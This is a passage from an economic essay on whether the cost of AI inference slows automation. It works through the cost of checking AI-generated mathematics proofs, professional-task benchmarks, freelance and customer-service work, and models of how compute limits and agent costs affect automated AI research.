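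The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up only 2.4% of the release, but that is weak evidence of the error rate among proofs that no expert has read closely. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take time to accept the results.

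Poor writing makes checking even slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Other readers were more positive, and one thought the papers he had seen cited earlier work better than before.

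Checking the proofs could easily cost more than finding them. Suppose two referees each need a 40-hour week to check an unformalised result, and their time is worth $150 an hour. Each result then costs $12,000 to check. If there is one main result per family, about 216 lack a Lean proof, so checking them all would cost $2.6 million and take more than eight years of full-time work.

OpenAI's August release gives a rough idea of the cost of finding such proofs. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed for ten results would cost roughly $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. That wording suggests $200 each, but in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) took it to mean up to $2,000 per problem. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many attempts had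 failed. Even if finding a successful proof cost $2,000, two weeks of expert reading would cost six times as much.

Spending more on inference would only add to the proofs waiting for referees. The money would be better spent translating the existing proofs into Lean, which OpenAI says it is continuing to do. Until they are translated, mathematicians outside the company have to do much of the checking. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences on the results, but that would not make up for the month a mathematician might lose checking a wrong proof.

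### Who would pay for a theorem

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. The problem is one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on related problems, alleged that the company had used their data and ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing to reach a solution. OpenAI denies the allegations, and the cost remains unconfirmed.

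If the $15 million figure is right, the company spent fifteen times the prize. That is about $17 per agent-hour if all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, far less than the $10,000 an hour that Ord imagined. The total was high because there were so many agents. At the invented salary above, the same money would employ 100 mathematicians for a year. Few mathematics departments could justify spending that much on one theorem, even a famous one.

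An AI laboratory also gets prestige for the money. Lee suggests that research mathematics may support OpenAI's claim to be approaching artificial general intelligence, which could help a planned stock-market listing at a reported value of up to $1.4 trillion. A $15 million bill is about 0.001% of that. If a famous proof raised the valuation by just 0.01%, the gain would be $140 million. But nobody has measured such an effect, and later proofs will presumably attract less attention than the first.

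Open problems are also useful for testing models, because a laboratory learns little from a test on which its best models already score nearly full marks. OpenAI expanded its work on open problems after its models reached that point on its existing mathematics benchmarks, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Epoch AI sells access to programs that check proposed solutions to a different set of open problems, and at one point in 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer.

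Finally, a laboratory may be able to use the attempts for reinforcement learning, because Lean can check the proofs without a human grader. If a $500 attempt helps make the next model better at long chains of reasoning, it may be worth more than the theorem itself. Its value depends on how far skill at proving theorems carries over to other work, which the published costs don't measure.

A laboratory with these motives doesn't much mind which theorems its model proves. Solving a few hundred of 4,000 problems is good publicity and a useful test, even if the model fails on the rest. A mathematics department usually cares about particular questions and needs to understand the answers, so it would benefit less from the same spending, and it has less money to spend.

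## Law, finance and customer service: does the wage decide?

Contract reviews, financial models and refund requests all have a market price, unlike theorems. If the cost of inference delays only the replacement of low-paid workers, we should expect employers to use AI for the work of lawyers and bankers before they use it in call centres. High pay lets an employer spend more on each attempt, but it doesn't make the attempt succeed, and it makes checking the result more expensive.

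### A day's work for 76 cents

OpenAI built a benchmark called GDPval to measure how well AI does ordinary professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as pricing an order of medical equipment or compiling an investigator's report on an insurance claim. Other experts compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

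*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) calculates the cost of 220 of these tasks. Professionals took an average of 6.7 hours per task, which cost $361 at the median wage for each occupation, or about $54 an hour. GPT-5's attempts cost about 76 cents each, 474 times less, and had a win rate of 39% against the professionals' work. But an expert needed almost two hours to assess each attempt, at a cost of $86.

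Suppose the professional tries GPT-5 once, checks the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The average cost is then

$0.76 + $86 + 61% × $361 = $307

The 474-fold advantage has shrunk to a saving of 15%. If the professional instead keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, an accepted result costs $222, including $2 for inference. GPT-4o, an older model, cost only 7 cents an attempt but had a win rate of 12.5%. Trying GPT-4o once and redoing the failures would have cost $402, more than doing the work without it.

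These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The experts probably earn more than the median wage, and they would get faster at checking with practice. But the tasks came with all the information they required. When the researchers cut the prompts by more than half, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A professional who spent half an hour writing out that context would use up $27 of the $54 saving.

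Newer models do better. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that by February 2026, judges rated 74% of GPT-5.2 Pro's results as at least equal to the professional's. If checking each result still cost $86, an accepted result would cost $116 plus inference. Even if the model were free and never failed, someone would still have to check the work, at $86 a result. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in late November, but the ranking compares models with one another and doesn't show how often a client would accept their work.

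### What high pay can and cannot buy

The same reasoning gives a limit on what any employer should pay for an attempt. As before, C is the inference cost of an attempt and p its chance of success. Let H be the cost of having a person do the whole task and r the cost of checking an attempt as a share of H. Trying the AI once and giving failures to the person is cheaper than using the person from the start if

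C + rH + (1 − p)H < H

which simplifies to

C < (p − r)H

A higher wage raises H, which raises the amount an employer can spend on inference if p is greater than r. But the person who checks a lawyer's work is usually another lawyer, so the cost of checking rises with the wage too. If p is smaller than r, the spending limit is below zero at every wage. On the GDPval tasks, r was 24%. GPT-5's p was above that, and it was worth up to $55 an attempt, while GPT-4o's p was below it, so GPT-4o was not worth using even for free.

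Brand and Burnham note that two hours of an experienced corporate lawyer's time could cost more than $600. If the average GDPval task took a $300-an-hour lawyer the same 6.7 hours, and success and checking time stayed the same, it would be worth paying up to about $307 for each GPT-5 attempt. For a worker on $22 an hour, the limit would be about $22. Both limits are far above 76 cents, so the difference in pay would not have changed whether GPT-5 was worth using. Even the least valuable of the 220 tasks, at $12.59, would have justified spending $1.90.

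Pay matters more when the best model is expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a test built from long projects, including one in banking operations, where each task may require a model to read hundreds of emails, messages and data files. Claude Fable 5 had the top score and cost more than $31 a task, about 800 times the cost of the cheapest model. If GDPval tasks cost that much to attempt and GPT-5's success rate applied, using AI would make sense only for tasks worth more than $204. The median task is worth $175, so employers would leave most tasks to people. At GPT-5.2 Pro's success rate, the threshold would fall to $62, and more than three-quarters of the tasks would be worth trying with AI.

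Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of the AA-Briefcase tasks, so each fully correct result would cost on average more than $1,000 in inference. A reviewer would have to check about 33 attempts to find one. At 15 minutes per attempt and $300 an hour, the review would cost about $2,500, more than twice as much as the inference. These figures overstate the cost of getting something useful, because a reviewer could often repair a good draft in a few minutes.

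The APEX-Agents benchmark covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law tasks that take an expert about two hours. The best model scored 30% in February. If checking takes 15 minutes, a firm could pay up to $105 per attempt to replace a lawyer on $300 an hour, but only $10.50 to replace a clerk on $30 an hour. This case supports the original claim most strongly, since only the law firm would buy at $31 per attempt. If checking takes 40 minutes, though, neither firm should use the AI. The tasks are difficult for models by design, so ordinary legal work may be easier. On a newer set of 122 professional workflows, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the best model passes 46%.

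### Mistakes and signatures

A missed error can cost far more than the work. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval, or up to 1.8% of all attempts, as catastrophic, meaning that using the result would have been harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of these errors out of their calculation. Suppose a catastrophic error costs $100,000 and a reviewer misses one in ten. At the 1.8% rate, the expected loss is about $180 an attempt, more than three times the $54 saving. People make disastrous mistakes too, so an employer should count only the additional risk from AI.

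Liability can raise or lower spending on AI. A law firm may refuse to use a model that invents precedents, or it may pay ten times as much for one that does so less often. The legal AI company Harvey and Artificial Analysis account for this risk in a test of legal work, where a document with a material hallucination (a significant invented claim) gets no credit even if it meets every other requirement.

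Licensing also limits how much AI can save. Suppose a filing takes a lawyer two hours, and the law requires a lawyer to read and sign it. If reading it responsibly takes one hour, AI can't save more than half the lawyer's time, however cheap inference becomes. The firm could easily afford expensive inference, but it would still have to pay a lawyer for the hour of review.

### Freelance projects at $22 an hour

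*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on work that pays much less. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients, include product animations, floor plans, music and games. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as finished work.

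When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Its half-dozen successes were worth $1,720 in total, averaging less than $300 each, so it had mostly completed the cheaper ones. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for three newer models, which had a fixed budget for each project. The last two columns below combine those budgets with the average project price and the average time evaluators took to judge a result in the first study, which was 11 minutes.

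| Model | Budget per attempt | Projects accepted | Inference per accepted project, at most | Most that an attempt is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $50 | 6.3% | $800 | $35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $50 | 8.3% | $600 | $49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $150 | 15.8% | $950 | $96 |

For all three models, the budget exceeds what an average client should spend on an attempt. Many attempts finished below the budget, so Fable 5 might have been worth using if a typical attempt cost less than $96. For a project at the median price of $200, that limit would be about $28.

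An attempt at one of these freelance projects is worth about 15% of what the person would cost, roughly the same as for GPT-5 on the GDPval tasks. The freelance figure is low because the agent usually fails, whereas on GDPval the reason is that checking is expensive. Checking a freelance project costs less than 1% of what the person would, so the price of inference can decide whether a client uses AI.

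The wage would make a large difference. If the same 28.9 hours required a specialist on $300 an hour, the specialist would cost $8,670 and an attempt by Fable 5 would be worth about $1,300. That would easily justify spending the full $150, whereas at an ordinary freelancer's rate the client should probably hire the freelancer.

That delay may not last long. If inference prices fall five- to tenfold a year, an attempt that costs $150 will cost $28 in 9 to 13 months, and even the client with the $200 project could try it. The client would still need a person for most projects until a better model is available, because Fable 5 fails on 84% of them.

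Checking could also cost more than the table assumes. The evaluators could compare the AI's work with a finished human version, but a client would not have one. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client would have had to open the 3D file to notice. The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the checking, but its AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted were not good enough.

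### The three-dollar customer-service case

Customer-service agents are also poorly paid, but many of their cases are much easier for AI than designing a bathroom. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models an ordinary query as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Kimi K2.6, the strongest open model when Epoch AI wrote in May, costs $4 per million output tokens. Even if input cost as much as output, a query would cost 3.6 cents and a ten-query conversation 36 cents.

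Gartner (2026), a business research company, nevertheless predicts that resolving a case with generative AI will cost more than $3 by 2030, which would be more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, suppliers to stop subsidising prices, and companies to use AI for complicated cases that need more tokens and more expensive staff to set up.

Gartner's forecast is hard to reconcile with the fall in prices. If the price of a given level of ability fell even fivefold a year, a 36-cent conversation would cost less than a tenth of a cent by 2030. For Gartner to be right, most of the $3 would have to come from harder cases, suppliers' margins and the systems around the model. Those systems can be substantial. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* lists software to coordinate the AI's steps, controls on what it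 may do, and tools that find the right company documents. Customer Service Manager's *Gartner’s AI Cost Prediction Is Wrong* blames suppliers that charge by usage and promise more than they can deliver. It presents the view of a company that sells customer-service technology, but it agrees with Gartner that buyers use more than they expect.

Both sides could be right about different cases. Suppose an easy case takes a person five minutes and a hard one takes fifteen. An offshore agent paid $10 an hour would cost $0.83 for the easy case and $2.50 for the hard one, while a domestic agent paid $30 an hour would cost $2.50 and $7.50. If AI resolves the easy case for $0.36, it is cheaper than either agent. If the hard case costs $3 in AI use, AI is cheaper than the domestic agent but not the offshore one. These wages and times are invented, but they show how a company could automate most of its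 cases and still save money by having people handle the hard ones.

A price per resolved case also leaves out the cases that AI fails to resolve. Those customers then have to explain the problem again to a person, and may be angrier. Suppose the AI resolves 60% of hard cases for $3 each, while the rest take a domestic agent 20 minutes instead of 15. The average case then costs $5.80 instead of $3, so the saving on the original $7.50 is $1.70 rather than $4.50.

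Gartner also predicts that rules guaranteeing customers the right to talk to a person will increase the number of staffed contacts by 30% by 2028. Companies might then have to rehire agents, possibly at higher pay. Like the $3 figure, this is a forecast by a company that sells advice on the subject, and customers may stop asking for a person if AI gets good enough. But if the forecast is right, the rules would limit automation even in a call centre where inference was almost free.

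### Difficulty relative to pay

Automation therefore depends on the cost per accepted result relative to the wage it replaces. The price of inference delays automation longest for work that is both hard for AI and poorly paid, such as a $200 animation that even the best model usually gets wrong. A small, cheap model can take over easy work at almost any wage. When the work is hard but well paid, as in corporate law, an employer can afford the best model and many attempts, provided checking them doesn't take too long.

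The original claim therefore holds when two tasks are equally difficult for AI and equally quick to check. It fails as a prediction about whole occupations, because pay is a poor guide to how difficult a job is for AI. In the GDPval results, the best models came close to matching professionals in government, retail and wholesale, which are not the best-paid sectors. How long a job takes people isn't a reliable guide either. On the Remote Labor Index, models were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. Current models take minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

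The amount of work also matters, especially if an employer has to pay for a system before using it. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that, at the costs of the time, automation would make economic sense for only 23% of the wages paid for tasks that depend on sight. Many firms did not have enough of this work to justify the upfront cost of a system.

Suppose a vision system costs $50,000 a year to build and maintain. It breaks even by replacing 250 hours of work at $200 an hour, or 2,500 hours at $20. A factory with several full-time inspectors could therefore automate their low-paid work long before a small clinic automated a specialist's. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a similar approach to estimate the cost of building systems for more than 420 job tasks. It counts the separate visual judgements each task requires and the possible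 answers to each judgement. Helping a zoologist identify an animal, for example, might take one judgement with 500 possible answers.

Since 2024, general models that can interpret images have become a realistic alternative for many of these tasks. A firm can pay for each image instead of training its own system, so even a business with one inspector can try AI. That makes the firm's size less important and the cost of each use more important. A firm still has upfront costs, because it has to connect the model to its cameras and records and test whether the model's mistakes are acceptable. The high failure rate on freelance design work also suggests that many visual tasks are still too difficult for general models. The comparison behind the 23% estimate is still the right one, but the estimate is too old to show how much of this work is worth automating now.

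### If computing power runs short

These comparisons assume that anyone can buy as much inference as they want at the posted price, but Epoch AI argues that this may stop being true. It estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would almost triple each year, and a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about 18 months.

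A shortage would affect long tasks first. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens a second for short queries, but only 500 million when each request includes 128,000 tokens of input. An agent that reads a large case file therefore uses about 40 times as much capacity per word of output as a chatbot answering a short question. Epoch AI puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, which might already exceed what the chips could supply if enough of it came from long requests.

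In that situation, the price of the largest models would rise until some buyers stopped paying for them. Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models, leaving the largest for uses productive enough to justify the price, such as programming. Everyday users would then be further behind the best available model than they are now, but their results would not necessarily get worse, because small models are improving fast enough to match today's best ones before long.

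The evidence for a shortage is uncertain. Token counts don't show how large the underlying models are, and part of the growth in demand came from price cuts that a shortage would reverse. More efficient models could also reduce the computing needed for each task, although they would give people new reasons to use AI.

Higher prices would affect the cases above very differently. If the price of inference tripled, an attempt at the average GDPval task would cost $2.28 instead of 76 cents, which a professional would hardly notice. Fable 5's budget for a freelance project would rise from $150 to $450. The specialist's client could still afford that, but the client with a $200 project would have to wait even longer to replace the freelancer.

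## Does costly inference slow automated AI research?

Expensive agents can slow research even at a laboratory that is willing to pay for them, because agents and experiments share a limited supply of chips.

### Dividing the chips

Suppose a laboratory has K units of compute for research. Each agent needs c units, so A agents leave E = K − cA for experiments. Economists often model the output from two inputs as

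R = A^α E^(1−α)

Here R is research output, and α is a number between zero and one. If the laboratory has 1% more agents, output rises by about α%. One extra chip for agents raises output by a fraction α / (cA), and one extra chip for experiments raises it by (1 − α) / E. At the best split these are equal, which gives

cA = αK and E = (1 − α)K

Agents therefore get a share α of the chips. Putting these amounts back into the first equation gives

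R = α^α (1 − α)^(1−α) × K × c^(−α)

The best share of chips to give agents doesn't depend on how much compute each agent needs. If each needs ten times as much, the laboratory gives agents the same share and runs a tenth as many of them. Output falls to about 50% of its former level if α is 0.3, and to 32% if α is 0.5. If each agent needs a hundred times as much compute, output falls to 25% and 10% respectively.

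Nobody has a good estimate of α for AI research. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests 0.7, because labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. At that value, a tenfold rise in c would reduce output to 20% of its original level. But AI research uses far more equipment than most fields. In METR's speedrun test, inference made up 10% to 30% of the cost of most runs. If α is in that range, a tenfold rise in c would leave 50% to 79% of output.

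Laboratories also have human researchers, so they can do without agents that cost too much. Let H be the number of people, and count each agent as one more researcher. The first agent raises output by a fraction α / H, but it takes c chips from experiments, which lowers output by (1 − α)c / K. It is worth running only if

cH / K < α / (1 − α)

The left side is the share of the laboratory's research compute needed to duplicate its whole staff with agents. The limit is 43% if α is 0.3 and 100% if α is 0.5.

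Suppose a laboratory employs 2,000 researchers (an invented number), each working 2,000 hours a year, and spends $11.9 billion a year on research compute, about Anthropic's minimum rate for the first half of 2026. The table compares the speed of research with and without agents, assuming the laboratory divides its chips optimally.

| Cost of agent work that would take a person an hour | Speed-up if α = 0.3 | Speed-up if α = 0.5 |
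|---|---|---|
| $1 | 6.0 times | 27 times |
| $10 | 3.0 times | 8.7 times |
| $100 | 1.6 times | 2.8 times |
| $1,000 | 1.01 times | 1.15 times |
| $10,000 | none | none |

At $1,000 an hour, nearly seven times METR's rate for a person, the laboratory should still run some agents. It should stop only when the price reaches about $1,300 an hour if α is 0.3, or $3,000 if α is 0.5. But at $1,000 an hour, agents speed up its research by only 1% if α is 0.3, or 15% if α is 0.5. A laboratory's willingness to pay several times the human wage is therefore weak evidence that agents are making its research much faster. It might pay $10,000 an hour for agents to work on one exceptional problem, but at that price they would not speed up its ordinary research.

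### When agents can't replace experiments

The formula above has an elasticity of substitution of one. A more general version, with equal weights on the two inputs, is

R = (½A^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is below one, agents and experiments are complements, and a shortage of either holds research back. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes

R = 2 / (1/A + 1/E)

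One unit each of agents and experiment compute gives an output of one. If experiment compute stays the same, ten times as many agents raise output to 1.82. As the number of agents grows without limit, 1/A approaches zero and output approaches 2. Output can't exceed 2 because the laboratory ends up with more ideas than it can test.

The maximum gain from adding agents is larger for a laboratory that starts with too few researchers. If it has one unit of experiment compute but only a tenth of a unit of agents, its output starts at 0.18, and unlimited agents could raise it elevenfold.

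If σ is above one, agents can make up for a lack of experiments, perhaps by designing better ones or learning more from small models. At σ = 2, output grows without limit as the laboratory adds agents. But when agents substitute easily for experiments, the laboratory also gives them a larger share of its chips while inference is cheap, so it has more to lose if inference becomes more expensive.

With the best split of the chips, output is 2K / (1 + √c)² when σ is 0.5, and ¼K(1 + 1/c) when σ is 2. When c is 1, a unit of agents needs as much compute as a unit of experiments. The table uses these formulas to show how much output remains after a tenfold rise in c.

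| Rise in the cost of agents | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1, with α = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 70% | 32% | 11% |
| From 0.1 to 1 | 43% | 32% | 18% |
| From 1 to 10 | 23% | 32% | 55% |

In every case, a 1% rise in c lowers output by about 1% multiplied by the agents' share of the compute. When c is low, agents that complement experiments use few of the chips, so a modest rise in c barely lowers output. If the agents instead replace experiments, they use nearly all the chips, and a tenfold rise in c cuts output by almost nine-tenths.

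### What laboratories' past choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the labs responded by buying much more compute per employee, compute can probably substitute for researchers fairly easily. In their first analysis, a 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute was associated with a 2.58% rise in research compute per employee, so they estimated σ at 2.58.

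In their second analysis, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close in size to the largest models, instead of raw compute. These experiments need more compute as the largest models grow, so a laboratory can buy more chips each year without being able to run more of them. They estimated σ at −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

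They had 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and little direct information about research compute. A press report said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that, in the second analysis, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first analysis is also fragile. When they priced compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes the inputs weak complements. Their headcounts included staff who do no research, and they had to estimate many wages from job advertisements and similar sources.

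Later figures from Epoch AI cast doubt on the one-third ratio. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. Final training runs took 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, 22.6% at Minimax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The companies therefore spent about three to nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs.

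Whitfill and Wu estimated research compute by multiplying the compute used to train released models by a third, so their figures may be far too low. The error would change σ only if its size varied from year to year.

The rest of the compute in Denain and Wu's estimates covers experiments, synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models), unreleased models and any research agents. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's reported training and research budgets for 2024, about $5 billion in total, because it did not know how OpenAI distinguished the two. The Minimax estimate depends heavily on a single video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million.

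These figures suggest that most research compute has gone to trying things out, but we can't use them to work out what agents contribute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth could have taken the share from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.1% to 10%. We would expect rapid growth if agents were becoming cheaper and could easily replace experiments, but also if they had simply become able to do work they couldn't do before.

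### How hard is the ceiling?

Critics at Epoch AI have argued that a shortage of experiments would soon halt a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. In response, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the fastest possible progress for different values of the substitution parameter ρ, assuming equal weights and a fixed stock of chips.

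| ρ | σ | Fastest progress with unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times today's pace |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Small differences in σ matter a great deal when it is near one, and Forethought doubts that manufacturing studies can settle them. Those studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas automation could multiply the number of researchers by thousands. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, while automated researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

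The answer depends mainly on whether AI research needs near-frontier experiments. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could a decade ago. Forethought argues that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were essential. That is a reasonable objection to Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, though a rapidly growing research workforce could have made up for the missing experiments. More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on models of a given ability with the same chips, so the input that the critics treat as fixed can grow.

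Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It estimates a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. These figures rest on judgement, including an intuition that a maximum speed-up below tenfold is implausible, and Forethought describes the work as a rough research note.

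Even within this range, the cost of inference would matter. Suppose a laboratory can afford enough agents to multiply its research labour by 1,000. If the agents became ten times as expensive, it could multiply its labour only by 100. With experiment compute fixed, the speed-up would fall from 32-fold to 10-fold if ρ is 0, and from about 10-fold to 6-fold if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is −1, the speed-up would barely change, because research is already close to its ceiling of twice the original speed.

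### Does better AI speed up research enough?

Research can also accelerate through a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether this loop is strong enough to keep speeding up progress without more people or chips. They call that self-sustaining acceleration. It requires

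return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

They took the return to research to be about one, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research had both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's ECI by about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

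Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point, compounded. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineering was still unclear. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over those 16 points, so by this measure the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

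Even that is probably generous, because the fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and covers only part of the research process. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. If research inputs have grown faster than they assumed, which OpenAI's 100-fold figure makes likely, the threshold rises. Cunningham and colleagues think the productivity gain from each extra point has been increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

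Their model also gives a way to estimate the gain from what a laboratory spends on running agents. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one extra ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more inference. If a laboratory spends its research budget sensibly, then

research effort gained per point = γ × share of the budget spent on running research agents

where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at the upper value, a gain of 15% would require agents to take about half of the budget. At the lower value, the whole budget would not quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the actual share, but they suspect that it is still low.

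The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Under the second method, each extra point would raise research effort by 9% only if agents already took between 29% and 58% of the budget. Either the engineers overestimated their gains or a better model helps research much more than the older studies suggest. A laboratory could help resolve this by publishing what it spends on research inference.

### Research that lowers the cost of agents

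Agents may slow research less over time if they find ways to make themselves cheaper. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an automated laboratory's algorithms improve at the rate

θ × Q^φ × F^λ

where Q is the quality of the algorithms and F is the research effort that comes from labour and compute. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ measures how past progress affects the next discovery, and λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. The number of agents is Q times the compute available for running them, divided by c. Better algorithms therefore provide more agents from the same chips.

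If σ is above one, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1. If σ equals one, the condition is φ + αλ > 1. If σ is below one, it is φ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible because research by people alone would then have been enough to make growth explosive. The cost c does not appear in any of these conditions, so in this model costly inference delays an explosion but doesn't determine whether one happens.

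The delay could still be long. If agents start out ten times as expensive to run, algorithms must become ten times as efficient before the laboratory can run as many agents as it could have at the lower price. That takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples annually, or one year if it increases tenfold annually. These estimates assume that inference algorithms improve as quickly as training algorithms.

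Agents are well suited to looking for this kind of saving because a laboratory can quickly check whether a program still gives the right answers and runs faster. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. But many such savings have a limit. If a program uses the chips at 50% efficiency, a perfect version could only double its speed. If two necessary processes each account for half of a laboratory's compute costs and agents can improve only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double.

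Some algorithmic improvements also work best in larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pre-training efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A laboratory without more training compute might therefore get little from some of the algorithms its agents find.

A lower c doesn't help with work that agents can't do at all. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements that get more AI research from each chip from those that shrink the share of tasks only people can do. If these tasks are essential, the laboratory still has to wait for its human researchers to do them, however low c is. The paper's model leaves out the compute used for experiments, so it can't show whether chips or people would limit research first.

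### Turning costly answers into cheap ones

A laboratory can also use expensive inference to train a model that is cheaper to run. It first lets a model spend a lot of compute on each problem, which researchers call amplification, and then trains a new model to give the improved answers directly, which they call distillation. The laboratory can repeat the cycle by giving the new model more compute.

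In his essay for Forethought, Ord uses DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero as an example. Given a position, its neural network estimated which moves a skilled player would choose and who would win. A search program called the network thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies, which made the system play much better but required much more computation per move. DeepMind had the system play 25,000 games against itself using this search, trained the network to predict the moves the search had favoured and the results of the games, and then repeated the process with the improved network.

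After 36 hours, the system with search was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to none. Training continued for 40 days and 29 million games. On the Elo scale, which measures the strength of chess and Go players, the final system was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were in the low 3,000s, so the network alone had reached roughly professional strength with a small fraction of the computation per move.

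But the network alone was still far weaker than the system with search. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the network would win about one game in 200,000 against that system. DeepMind also had to run the search during training. Amplification and distillation had produced a network that played well with little inference, but the best play still required a lot of it.

A laboratory that runs many agents could save a lot of money. Suppose a task costs $100 with heavy inference, and the laboratory spends $10 million on 100,000 solutions. If it can then use them to train a model that does similar tasks equally well for $1, it saves $99 per task and recovers the $10 million after about 101,000 tasks. With 30,000 agents each finishing one task a day, that takes less than four days. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of training.

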